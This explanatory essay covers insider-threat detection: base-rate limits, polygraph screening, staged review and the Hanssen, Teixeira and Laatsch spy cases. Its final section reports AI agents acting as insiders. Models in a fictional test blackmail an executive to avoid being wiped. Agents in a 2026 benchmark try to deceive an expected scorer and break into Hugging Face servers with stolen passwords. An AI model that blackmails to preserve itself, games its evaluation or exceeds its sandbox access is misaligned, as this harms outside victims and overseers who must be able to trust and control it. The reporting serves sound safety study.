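The company in the ADAMS tests produced about 150,000 user-days a month. At a base rate of 0.08%, 120 of them are malicious. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 96 of these, along with 7,494 innocent ones, so its precision is 1.3%. If only 10 user-days are malicious, it flags 8 of them and about 7,500 innocent ones, and its precision falls to 0.1%. This drop comes entirely from the lower base rate. The detector's lift is about 16 in both cases, meaning that a user-day it flags is about 16 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random.

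If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, either list would keep about eight analysts busy full time. In the second case, they would find eight malicious days a month, perhaps all the work of one thief.

For half the alarms to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so

$$f=\frac{\pi r}{1-\pi}$$

With 120 malicious user-days, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.064%, or about one in 1,560 innocent user-days. With 10 malicious user-days, it would have to fall to 0.0053%, or about one in 18,750.

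Improving recall raises precision much less than reducing the false positive rate does. In the company with 120 malicious days, raising recall from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 1.3% to 1.6%, while halving the false positive rate increases it to 2.5%.

A lack of alarms is less reassuring than it looks. In that company, more than 99.98% of unflagged days are innocent, but so are 99.92% of all days.

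### Intruders and spies

Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. He imagined a site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten records. If each block of ten records counts as one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

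With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 innocent events, about two thirds of the alarms would be true. Reducing recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 innocent events, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be true even with perfect recall.

Axelsson thought a security officer would soon ignore a system if half its alarms were false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. In the published tests he looked at, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times his target. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the target, but in the largest test their recall fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks.

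His base rate was an assumption, as he acknowledges, and so was his choice of ten records as the unit. A masquerader might leave traces in many more than ten records. Similarly, an insider who steals on ten days gives a detector ten chances to catch the theft. A detector with an independent 20% chance of flagging each of those days has an 89% chance of flagging at least one. An employer can therefore accept low recall on individual days in exchange for fewer false alarms.

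The same arithmetic appears in the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the use of polygraphs to screen government employees. Its hypothetical example has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and a test with an accuracy index (the same measure as AUC) of 0.90. The first three columns below come from the report, and the last two are calculated from them.

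| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 16% | 0.5% |
| Avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 0.4% | 4.9% |

These figures are consistent with the stated accuracy. If the test scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.90 means their centers are 1.81 standard deviations apart. Catching 8 of the 10 spies then produces about 1,660 false alarms, and catching 2 produces about 40.

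An AUC of 0.90 was generous, since the National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data. At that accuracy, under the same bell-curve assumption, catching 8 spies would produce about 2,460 false alarms. The studies the council used to measure accuracy all concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a known event. Screening questions are vaguer, so the committee expected screening to be less accurate. PRODIGAL's ensemble averaged an AUC of 0.85 on planted cases, so it would face much the same trade-off between missed spies and false alarms.

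The committee concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on them in employee screening. It accepted that they might still deter spies or prompt confessions, since both effects depend on people believing that the test works. But it warned that officials who also believed this might relax other precautions.

The Department of Energy later cut its screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing a tenth as many people produces about a tenth as many false alarms. The cut improves precision only if spies are more common in the remaining jobs, though a spy in one of those jobs could also do more damage.

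### Screening in stages

These calculations treat an alarm as a final verdict. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) objected to this assumption in a debate about Total Information Awareness, a DARPA research program on finding terrorists through data. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had told Congress that even a 99.9% accurate system could wrongly identify up to 3 million Americans a year.

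Jensen and colleagues say such critics assumed that a program would judge each person separately, give a yes-or-no answer and go through the data only once. Their simulation used links between people, ranked people by suspicion and went through the data repeatedly. They report that this could greatly improve accuracy, and that later passes needed much less data. They call their model extremely simple and say it isn't a defense of any particular system.

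*Multi-Stage Classification* (Senator, 2005) examines the trade-offs in using a series of classifiers, each more accurate and resource-intensive than the last, and collecting more data on fewer cases at each stage. An employer might have a computer rank everyone's activity logs, spend ten minutes comparing each flagged person's record with their projects and calendar, and then spend four hours on each case that still looks suspicious.

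The table applies this process to 10,000 employees, 10 of them malicious. In the columns for separate errors, every stage passes 80% of the remaining insiders and 10% of the remaining innocent people. The columns for shared errors have the same first stage, but each later stage passes 95% of the insiders and 90% of the innocent people who reach it.

| People remaining | Separate errors: malicious | Separate errors: innocent | Precision | Shared errors: malicious | Shared errors: innocent | Precision |
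|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After the logs | 8 | 999 | 0.8% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |
| After the short review | 6.4 | 100 | 6% | 7.6 | 899 | 0.8% |
| After the full review | 5.1 | 10 | 34% | 7.2 | 809 | 0.9% |

If the stages' errors are independent, their combined lift is about 340, although no single stage has a lift above 8. The two reviews take about 590 hours, while fully reviewing everyone would take 40,000. The process misses nearly half the insiders, but it does better against plots that involve several people. If three conspirators each have an independent 51% chance of being flagged at every stage, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be, which gives the analyst a lead on the others.

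With shared errors, the reviews achieve almost nothing. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(I=1\mid\text{all passed})}{P(I=0\mid\text{all passed})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{k}\frac{P(\text{pass }k\mid I=1,\text{ passed earlier stages})}{P(\text{pass }k\mid I=0,\text{ passed earlier stages})}$$

Each later stage's false positive rate has to be measured on innocent people whom earlier stages have flagged. A review might clear 90% of randomly chosen innocent employees but only 10% of innocent system administrators whose nightly work looks like theft. If the first stage flags mostly these administrators, the review will clear far fewer than 90% of the innocent people it receives.

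Jensen and colleagues also criticize the ACM for multiplying monthly false alarms into an annual total. This assumes that the system would accuse mostly different people each month, which is unlikely. They estimate that it exaggerated the total by up to ten times.

In the company with 7,494 falsely flagged days a month, 300 people with unusual jobs could produce nearly all of them by each setting off the detector on 25 days. This would spare most employees, but it would make repeated alarms about the same person much weaker evidence.

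That makes it harder to solve the problem by waiting for more alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Suppose 0.08% of employees are malicious, and a weekly detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. If its errors were independent, one alarm would raise the probability that an employee is malicious to 1.3%, two in a row to 17% and three to 77%. But when an administrator sets off the detector every week, the errors aren't independent, and the third alarm adds almost no evidence to the first. Waiting for the third alarm also gives a real thief two more weeks to steal files.

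Later stages therefore need different evidence, such as a manager's account of what the employee was working on. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know the earlier score. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe guilty can show the physical responses expected of liars, so giving a polygraph to someone who knows they are under suspicion could repeat the original false alarm.

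Studying false alarms can reduce them too. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyze false positives as deeply as true ones. If an analyst finds that one administrator's 25 alarms all come from a nightly backup, a single rule can remove them. The rule needs to be narrow because exempting all the administrator's copying would give him an easy way to steal data.

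Staged screening is sound in theory, but there is little evidence of how well it works against insiders. In 2003 the National Research Council found good theoretical reasons to combine tests but no serious studies of doing so. Goldberg and colleagues later showed that PRODIGAL's rankings could serve as a first stage, but they were still researching the pattern detection and threat assessment meant for the later stages.

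### What six insiders can show

Rarity also makes a detector hard to evaluate. Suppose a test contains six insiders and the detector finds five, a recall of 83%. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the recall *p* at which finding five or more would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$6p^5(1-p)+p^6=0.025$$

This gives *p* = 0.36. The upper end is the recall at which finding five or fewer would be equally unlikely, so 1 − *p*⁶ = 0.025, and *p* = 0.996. The result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses anywhere from almost none to nearly two thirds of insiders. If the detector had found 50 out of 60, the interval would run from just over 70% to just over 90%. Narrowing the margin to about 5 percentage points either way would take more than 200 insiders.

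The calculation also assumes that the six cases are independent, but the six users planted in October 2012 belonged to two groups carrying out the same plot, so they were closer to two cases than six. If a detector finds two cases out of two, the interval for its detection rate runs from 16% to 100%. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that, because the planted cases were rare and varied, they had very little repeated data for testing how robust their methods were.

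The false positive rate is much easier to measure than recall, because a single month contains about 150,000 innocent user-days. An employer can therefore estimate an analyst's workload quite accurately while having little idea how many insiders the detector misses. With 120 malicious user-days and the false positive rate still at 5%, a detector with 36% recall has a precision of 0.6%, and one with 99.6% recall has a precision of 1.6%. Nearly every alarm is false for both detectors, but the first misses 77 malicious days and the second probably misses at most one.

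A real company can't measure its detector's recall because it doesn't know how many insiders it missed. Suppose it discovers six, five through its detector and one through a colleague's tip. The detector's recall is 83% if there were no others, 50% if four more remain undiscovered, and 25% if 14 more do, and the company would have the same case files whichever was true.

Checking some of the people the detector didn't flag would help in principle. Suppose it leaves 9,000 employees unflagged and four of them are malicious. A full investigation of 500, chosen at random, would have about an 80% chance of finding none of the four. Finding none would show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3 in 500, or 54 insiders among the 9,000. The employer would also have to investigate 500 people it had no reason to suspect.

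An employer could estimate its total number of insiders by comparing those found by a detector with those found through tips, much as ecologists estimate animal populations from two separate catches. If the detector finds five insiders, tips identify four, and two people appear on both lists, the estimated total is 5 × 4 / 2 = 10. This assumes that the two methods are independent, but careless insiders are probably easier to catch by either method, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The small overlap also makes the estimate imprecise, since it would fall to 6.7 if three people were on both lists and rise to 20 if only one were.

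In *Probabilistic Modeling of Insider Threat Detection Systems*, Ruttenberg, Blumstein and colleagues (2017) propose a probabilistic model of the organization to forecast how a detector will perform before and during its deployment. A manager could use such a model to see how workload and missed thefts vary across a range of plausible base rates. But the model can't supply the true base rate, so any forecast that depends on it is no more certain than the manager's guess at that rate.

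### Learning from a handful of labels

A classifier trained on 10 malicious user-days and 149,990 innocent ones can keep its average error tiny by learning nothing about the 10. One remedy is to give both groups equal weight in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If ℓᵢ is the error on record *i*, and there are *n*₁ malicious and *n*₀ innocent records, the weighted loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{2n_1}\sum_{\text{malicious}}\ell_i+\frac{1}{2n_0}\sum_{\text{innocent}}\ell_i$$

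Each malicious record now counts as much as about 15,000 innocent ones. An innocent record mislabeled as malicious gets the same weight, so a single labeling error can have a large effect on the classifier. The classifier's output also needs to be converted back to the true base rate, as it does with Noever's balanced data.

Discarding most of the innocent records also balances the data and makes training faster, but it can remove the examples a classifier needs to avoid false alarms. Suppose the company's two backup administrators account for 50 of the innocent user-days. A random sample of 1,000 innocent days has about a 72% chance of including none of theirs. In that case, the classifier would have no example of honest backup work to compare with theft.

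Neither remedy adds any information about insiders. If a company knows of five malicious employees and records 100 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each true of half the staff, about six of them will have the same value for all five employees by chance. A classifier could easily treat those features as signs of malice. Using fewer features reduces this risk, although the weaker features helped PRODIGAL in its first tests.

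Bootstrapped prediction is meant to get more training examples from unlabeled data. Azaria and colleagues, from the University of Maryland's ADAMS team, applied it to the team's online game about working in a secure facility. This kind of method generally trains a classifier on the few known cases, scores everyone else, adds the most confident predictions to the training data as if they were true labels, and repeats.

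Because insiders are rare, the classifier's "malicious" labels are unreliable. Suppose 10 employees out of 10,000 are malicious and the company knows of three. If the classifier labels the ten highest-scoring unlabeled people as malicious in each round, it adds 20 labels in two rounds. Only seven undiscovered insiders exist, so at least 13 of those labels must be wrong. If it finds two insiders in the first round and one in the second, 23 people will be labeled malicious, of whom 17 are innocent. In the third round, the classifier will search for people who resemble those 17 as well as the six real insiders.

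Adding innocent labels is much safer. If the program labels the 5,000 lowest-scoring people as innocent, at most seven of those labels can be wrong. However, the classifier could already distinguish these people easily from insiders, so their labels do little to improve it on the difficult cases.

The game's designers had assigned the malicious roles, so they could check predictions against the actual roles. But the team's figures imply that there were at most seven malicious players. If so, each one caught or missed would change recall by at least 14 percentage points, which makes it hard to compare learning methods.

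An employer doesn't know in advance which employees are malicious, but its analysts can supply labels by investigating alarms. When an analyst clears a backup administrator, the classifier gets an example of innocent work that looks like theft. These labels cover only people the detector already ranks highly, so a kind of theft that it ranks low may never enter the training data. Investigating some employees at random would avoid that bias, but with one malicious insider per 1,000 employees, analysts would have to investigate about 1,000 people for each one they found.

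## How do insider threat programs perform in real organizations?

DARPA's ADAMS program included a trial that could have shown how many of a detector's alarms are worth investigating at a real company. In the trial, one copy of the detector, PRODIGAL, processed real records with unmasked names and no planted insiders. Reardon and colleagues report that security staff reviewed the highest-scoring user-days and sent feedback to the researchers, who had no access to the data.

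The description of the trial doesn't include how many flagged days the staff reviewed, how many had innocent explanations, or whether any led to a thief. Goldberg and colleagues wrote a few months earlier that the feedback was still to come. The company may have had good reasons to keep the results private, especially if it caught somebody. But Reardon and colleagues still listed evaluation in operational settings as future work and proposed a new 18-month study, so the trial probably didn't settle how well detection works in practice.

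In one example from the research data, user 410400's activity on September 9, 2014, ranked highest in the month. The analyst's screen put several of this person's file counts in the most extreme 0.0001% of all users that day. In a company of 5,500 people, even the most extreme person is 1 in 5,500, or 0.018%. The 0.0001% figure probably comes from a smooth curve that the program fits to each feature, and it may greatly exaggerate how rare the behavior was. The analyst could open the underlying file events, but Reardon and colleagues don't explain what the user was doing.

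The proposed study would have needed a team of four and covered 5,000 users by its eighth month. Its main measure was "relevance", the share of top-ranked user-days that an analyst agrees are unusual. If an analyst found 45 of the top 50 days unusual, relevance would be 90%, even if nightly backups explained all 45. The team also planned to measure how long analysts took to decide whether an unusual day had an innocent explanation or deserved further investigation. An employer would learn much more from a published count of the days in each group than from relevance.

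### What American agencies have to do

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning's leak. It requires federal agencies that operate or use classified computer networks to run programs to deter and detect insider threats. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require each agency to appoint a senior official to run its program, monitor user activity on classified networks and train employees to report concerns. The program's analysts must also be able to combine activity logs with personnel, security and counterintelligence records. Contractors that hold classified information have had similar duties since 2016.

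The government has also changed how it checks people who hold security clearances. It used to reinvestigate them at fixed intervals, usually every five years for Top Secret. It now uses continuous vetting, which automatically searches criminal, financial and other records and sends an alert when something new appears. The Defense Department had enrolled its clearance holders by the end of 2021. The government now learns of an arrest or a large debt much sooner. But most people with debts aren't spies, and someone with a grievance and a clean record may not trigger an alert.

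Private companies mostly buy their monitoring software. The company in the ADAMS tests, for example, used SureView for routine security work. Commercial behavior-analytics products typically give each person a risk score based on their own past behavior and that of their peers, and alert an analyst when the score gets too high. Many organizations also rely on simpler rules. In 2017, Goldberg and colleagues described detectors for specific "tells", such as unusual file copying, as typical of current practice.

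An agency can meet all of these requirements and still miss a spy, because the rules cover whether it collects logs and trains staff but not how many malicious insiders it misses.

### The hunt for Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow on and off from November 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. He betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom lost their lives. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the most detailed public account and draws on more than 200 interviews and 368,000 pages of records.

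In 1985 and 1986, the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important source they had inside the Soviet government. An FBI task force couldn't work out which FBI employees had seen the files on two of these sources, because the FBI kept poor records of access. The task force investigated none of them, and reported in 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

In 1993, a later joint team listed 40 CIA employees who'd had access to the lost operations, including Aldrich Ames, whom the FBI arrested the next year. The team made no comparable list for the FBI, where Hanssen worked.

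The FBI then searched for another spy, believed to be even more damaging than Ames, and soon settled on a CIA officer. The inspector general's public summary doesn't name him, but CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* identifies him as Brian Kelley. Kelley had uncovered evidence against Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying, and somebody had warned Moscow about the investigation. Kelley says that only about seven people at the CIA knew of it and that investigators had ruled out the other six, but the warning had come from Hanssen.

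The inspector general considers the first choice of suspect understandable. But investigators mishandled later evidence, according to accounts given to CBS News by Kelley, his lawyer and a person present when the Russian file was opened.

| Evidence | What it suggested | How investigators read it |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley passed an FBI polygraph | He might be innocent | He was an "ice man" who could beat the test |
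| An FBI agent posing as a Russian offered him an escape, and Kelley reported it the next morning | He had nothing to escape from | He had seen through the trick |
| His home contained a marked map of a nearby park | He went jogging there | He had marked places to exchange documents |
| The spy's voice on a Russian recording wasn't his | Somebody else was the spy | He had used an intermediary |

Bayes' rule shows the problem with the first reading. Suppose 90% of innocent officers and 60% of spies pass a polygraph. Passing then multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If investigators assume that this particular spy is skilled enough to be certain of passing, the multiplier becomes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and passing slightly raises the odds of guilt. But under that assumption, failing would have proved Kelley innocent, which the investigators would probably not have accepted.

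According to the inspector general, they became so convinced of Kelley's guilt partly because they believed an objective, scientific process had produced their suspect. A detector's score could have the same effect on an analyst. CBS News reports that 8 of about 25 investigators believed Kelley, and the inspector general found that several senior FBI managers also doubted the case. The FBI's 70-page report to the Justice Department included none of these doubts and described Kelley as a significant spy.

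The case ended after the FBI offered money in Moscow for information that it hoped would convict Kelley. The FBI obtained a Russian intelligence file containing the recording, and someone at the bureau recognized Hanssen's voice.

### The evidence in the FBI's own computers

Hanssen made thousands of searches in the FBI's case system for sensitive material he had no reason to see, including files on the hunt for him. He also searched for his own name, his address and the sites where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system logged searches, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after an allegation of wrongdoing, and nobody had made one against him.

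The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concludes that an audit would have identified Hanssen as someone worth investigating. This is probably right, though its reviewers already knew he was the spy. Some honest agents may look up their own names out of curiosity, and the public summary gives no figure for how many did. Agents who repeatedly searched for their own address and also read restricted spy cases would be rarer. The FBI could have tested a rule that flagged this combination on a month of records, without machine learning.

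Several people also reported concerns about Hanssen. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash at Hanssen's home. The supervisor dismissed the concern, partly because the FBI had no procedure for passing it on. Later, FBI computer specialists found password-breaking software on Hanssen's machine and reported it. Hanssen said he had needed it to connect a color printer, and nothing went into his security file. According to CBS News, Earl Pitts, another FBI agent convicted of spying, told the FBI that it might want to look at Hanssen.

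Each incident had a possible innocent explanation, as David Szady, who ran the investigation, argues in his defense. He asks whether hacking into a computer or spending $75,000 on home improvements would be enough to identify a spy. He also says the FBI couldn't analyze every employee's finances and that the leads kept pointing to the CIA. These are fair objections to accusing Hanssen on the basis of any one sign, but they don't explain why the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees in this search, although it had information suggesting that the spy might be one of them.

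The FBI also had some reason to worry about false alarms. After Ames's arrest, managers in its national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but senior leaders refused, largely because innocent employees would fail. The National Research Council later estimated how many innocent people would fail such tests. Reviewing search logs would have been less intrusive, because an auditor could have cleared many employees without questioning them.

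Audits might also have deterred Hanssen. He told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. This claim comes from a convicted spy whose explanations on other points the inspector general doubted. But he did stop spying in December 1991, when he knew a new search for a spy was starting.

The inspector general made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI. Progress was slow. In 2003 the FBI declined to improve the security of its old case system because it planned to replace the system, then abandoned the replacement in 2005. The office's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), gave the FBI mixed marks. In one case, FBI analyst Leandro Aragoncillo had sent dozens of classified documents to opposition leaders in the Philippines. According to the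 Los Angeles Times' *FBI called vulnerable to spying* (2007), the review described a system that might work better in theory than in practice. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that the FBI agreed with all the recommendations and said it would continue working on them.

### Jack Teixeira's supervisors

By 2022, agencies had been subject to the executive order for more than a decade. That summer, colleagues at an Air National Guard base on Cape Cod saw Jack Teixeira, a 20-year-old computer technician, reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. A month later, someone saw him taking notes from it on a Post-it note. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) describes at least four such incidents, the last in January 2023. Some supervisors knew he shouldn't have been reading the material, but they told him to shred his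 notes and didn't alert the proper authorities.

According to CBS News, Teixeira's supervisors didn't know he was sharing secrets on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The government discovered the leak after the documents spread to other websites, and arrested him in April 2023. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

The logs were useful mainly after the leak became public. According to the FBI's affidavit, they showed that Teixeira had opened one of the leaked documents, and that he had searched classified reports for the word "leak" on the day newspapers reported it. Like Hanssen, he was using his access to follow the investigation. Such a search is a strong clue once investigators know about a leak, but many honest analysts probably made the same search that week.

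His colleagues had better evidence earlier, because they knew what his job was. The Air Force Inspector General (2023) found that a few members of the unit had a fuller picture of his behavior and deliberately held back details, fearing that security officials might "overreact". According to The Independent, three members knew they had a duty to report and intentionally did not. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

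The inspector general's report, quoted by Good Morning America, estimates that reporting Teixeira to security officials would have shortened the leaks "by several months". This assumes that the officials would have acted, and security officials did not act on a warning about Hanssen. The estimate is still reasonable. Officials could have restricted Teixeira's access without proof that he was leaking, because he had no need for the documents whatever his motive.

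### An insider in the Insider Threat Division

Nathan Laatsch, who had worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) since 2019, was an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance in the division that looks for insider threats. In March 2025 he sent an email criticizing the Trump administration and offering classified information to a friendly foreign government. According to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, the FBI began investigating after that offer. It arrested him on May 29, after he had left material at an agreed location, and he pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026.

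JNS reports that Laatsch thought he was giving the secrets to a foreign official, but the recipient was an undercover FBI agent. Prosecutors said he had copied the information by hand onto a notepad at his desk. A detector that monitors printers and removable drives would not record this copying, though it might record which documents he opened. As a technical employee of the division, he was also in a good position to know what the agency monitored.

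The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia attributes the start of the operation to a tip. The case can still be read as a success, since the FBI controlled the handover once it knew about the offer. The public record also doesn't rule out that the DIA's monitoring had already flagged him, because prosecutors might have kept that secret to protect their methods.

### How insiders come to light

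All three men were exposed through the people who received their secrets. The Russians kept a file on Hanssen, Teixeira's audience passed his documents on, and Laatsch had to write to a stranger to find a buyer or an ally. Spies and leakers need a recipient, so investigators have a source of evidence outside the employer's logs. Saboteurs who delete data and clerks who pay themselves through false accounts need no recipient, so investigators can't rely on this source to catch them.

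We can't tell from three famous cases how insiders are usually found, and court cases leave out those that employers settle quietly. The best statistics are on fraud. In its 2024 survey of about 1,900 cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that 43% came to light through a tip, three times the share found by internal audit, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees. The survey covers only detected frauds that a member of the association investigated, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all frauds tips uncover. Monitoring is still useful because investigators often need logs to confirm a tip.

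Figures on how well monitoring works tend to come from companies that sell it. DTEX, a maker of monitoring software, funded the Ponemon Institute's 2025 survey, which put the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. That average covers careless mistakes and stolen passwords as well as deliberate theft, so it is a poor guide to how long a thief goes unnoticed. Buyers could ask vendors how many alerts their customers get, how long each takes to check and how many involve real wrongdoing. They could also run a trial like the one proposed for PRODIGAL.

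The harm done by a single mistaken investigation is easier to see. The investigation of Kelley included round-the-clock surveillance, phone taps, a secret search of his home and several sting operations. The FBI arrested Hanssen only about three months after identifying him.

### The cost of suspicion

Kelley was suspended on full pay for about a year and a half. According to his lawyer, investigators threatened him with charges that carry the death penalty and told his sisters, daughters, friends and colleagues that he was a Russian agent. The FBI later exonerated him, and he returned to the CIA, where he taught other investigators about the mistakes in the case. Szady conceded to CBS News that Kelley "may have been wronged", but said he would do nothing differently, because the investigation eventually caught the spy.

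The outcome does little to defend the method, because investigators found the file that cleared Kelley while looking for evidence against him. If the Russian source had sold a file without a recording, prosecutors might still have been considering charges against the wrong man. A simple safeguard would be to write down, before each test, which result would count in the suspect's favor. Another would be to ask people outside the team to argue for a different suspect. The CIA's investigators might have filled that role, but the inspector general found that they weren't equal partners in the search.

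Bias can enter much earlier, through the choice of whom to examine. The FBI showed institutional bias when it looked at another agency before its own. The signs that programs use can also introduce bias. An employee with relatives abroad has more foreign contacts and travel to report than one whose family lives nearby, so a rule based on foreign ties will flag immigrants more often even if they are no more likely to spy. Agencies reply that foreign governments do recruit through family ties, and Herbig's figures on divided loyalties give that some support. An agency can test whether its rules are fair by comparing how often they flag innocent people in different groups, but it has far too few confirmed spies to compare how often the rules miss guilty people.

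American law gives employees limited protection from monitoring. Employers can generally monitor their own computers, especially if staff have agreed to it, and government systems display a monitoring notice at login. European law is stricter. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how closely it would monitor him.

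Privacy protection can also make a detector harder to evaluate, as the coded records did for the ADAMS researchers. An organization can keep names coded until a case passes a first review, which limits what its analysts learn about innocent people. But analysts who can't see a person's project or calendar will clear fewer innocent people at that stage.

A whistleblower who collects documents to report fraud to an inspector general may leave the same log entries as someone who collects them for a newspaper or a foreign government. Executive Order 13587 forbids agencies from using their insider threat programs against lawful whistleblowing, but an analyst may not know whether the activity is lawful whistleblowing until they have opened the person's files.

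Critics also argue that monitoring damages trust. The strongest reply is the FBI's experience. Its security before 2001 was "based on trust", in the inspector general's words, and Hanssen exploited this for two decades. But the critics have a point. In Teixeira's unit, the people who knew most about him kept quiet because they expected security officials to treat him too harshly. More people might report a colleague if they believed the first response would be a conversation and a check on what that colleague needs to read.

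## How far does the human insider serve as a precedent for an AI agent that defects?

Some organizations now give software the kind of access that Hanssen and Teixeira had. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions, such as opening a file or running a command, often without waiting for approval. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military runs models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users.

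Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and the AI Policy Network. They reduce insider risk to authorized access and a damaging action, and argue that a model can have the access and take the action. Like an employee, it may pursue a goal the organization didn't intend and hide what it is doing. They cite Hanssen, Manning and Montes as human parallels and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

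This argument is convincing about damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaks it. It is less useful for detection because the official definitions behind it include unwitting harm, so they cover both an agent that misreads an instruction and one that works against its owner. Most official rules also define an insider as a person. Pistillo and colleagues recommend extending vetting and monitoring to models, but they didn't test whether measures designed for employees work on software.

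*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the analogy "precise". It says the most dangerous human insiders have absorbed a subtly wrong version of their organization's goals. Few of the known spies fit that description. The most common motives Herbig found were money and divided loyalties, and Laatsch offered secrets because he opposed the government he worked for. The survey also concludes that no pre-deployment test can detect an "agentic insider threat", but it defines the term as an agent that behaves correctly when tested. The conclusion follows from that definition and leaves open whether any such agents exist.

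ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues that most insider incidents come from access, convenience and weak oversight, and that a model of insider threats built around intent misses them. On this view, an AI agent that causes harm may be more like a careless employee than a spy.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the study "Agentic Misalignment", which treated models as possible insider threats. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes fictional scenarios in the study that threatened a model's goals or its continued existence. In one, a model that was due to be wiped at 5 p.m. threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he canceled the wipe. The table combines the blackmail rates that VentureBeat and NDTV reported.

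| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Models also leaked sensitive information to competitors. Anthropic found that models from every developer did such things when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. NDTV notes that the researchers gave the models only two options.

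The experiment by Taylor and colleagues shows why these percentages need careful interpretation. Every student they approached agreed to betray the team, but that does not mean every employee sells secrets. To estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in real use, an employer would also need to know how often the model gets into a situation like the one tested. At a blackmail rate of 96%, a company that ran a million tasks could expect about ten cases if the situation arose in 1 task out of 100,000, and none if it never arose.

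The study improves on the planted cases in the ADAMS tests because the models produced the threats themselves. But it measured its rates on models from the first half of 2025, which developers have since replaced.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A case from July 2026 involved newer models and a real victim. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access.

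Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other routes, and found that the service supplying them with software packages also let them leave notes for one another. On July 8 one of them used it to ask for ideas. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI.

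Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They could have submitted these and passed, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so much of what they did next was an attempt to fool the scorer they expected.

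Some of them tried to learn about the scorer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 an agent found passwords belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day, agents used these passwords and flaws in the company's systems to start running their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

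About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards turned off.

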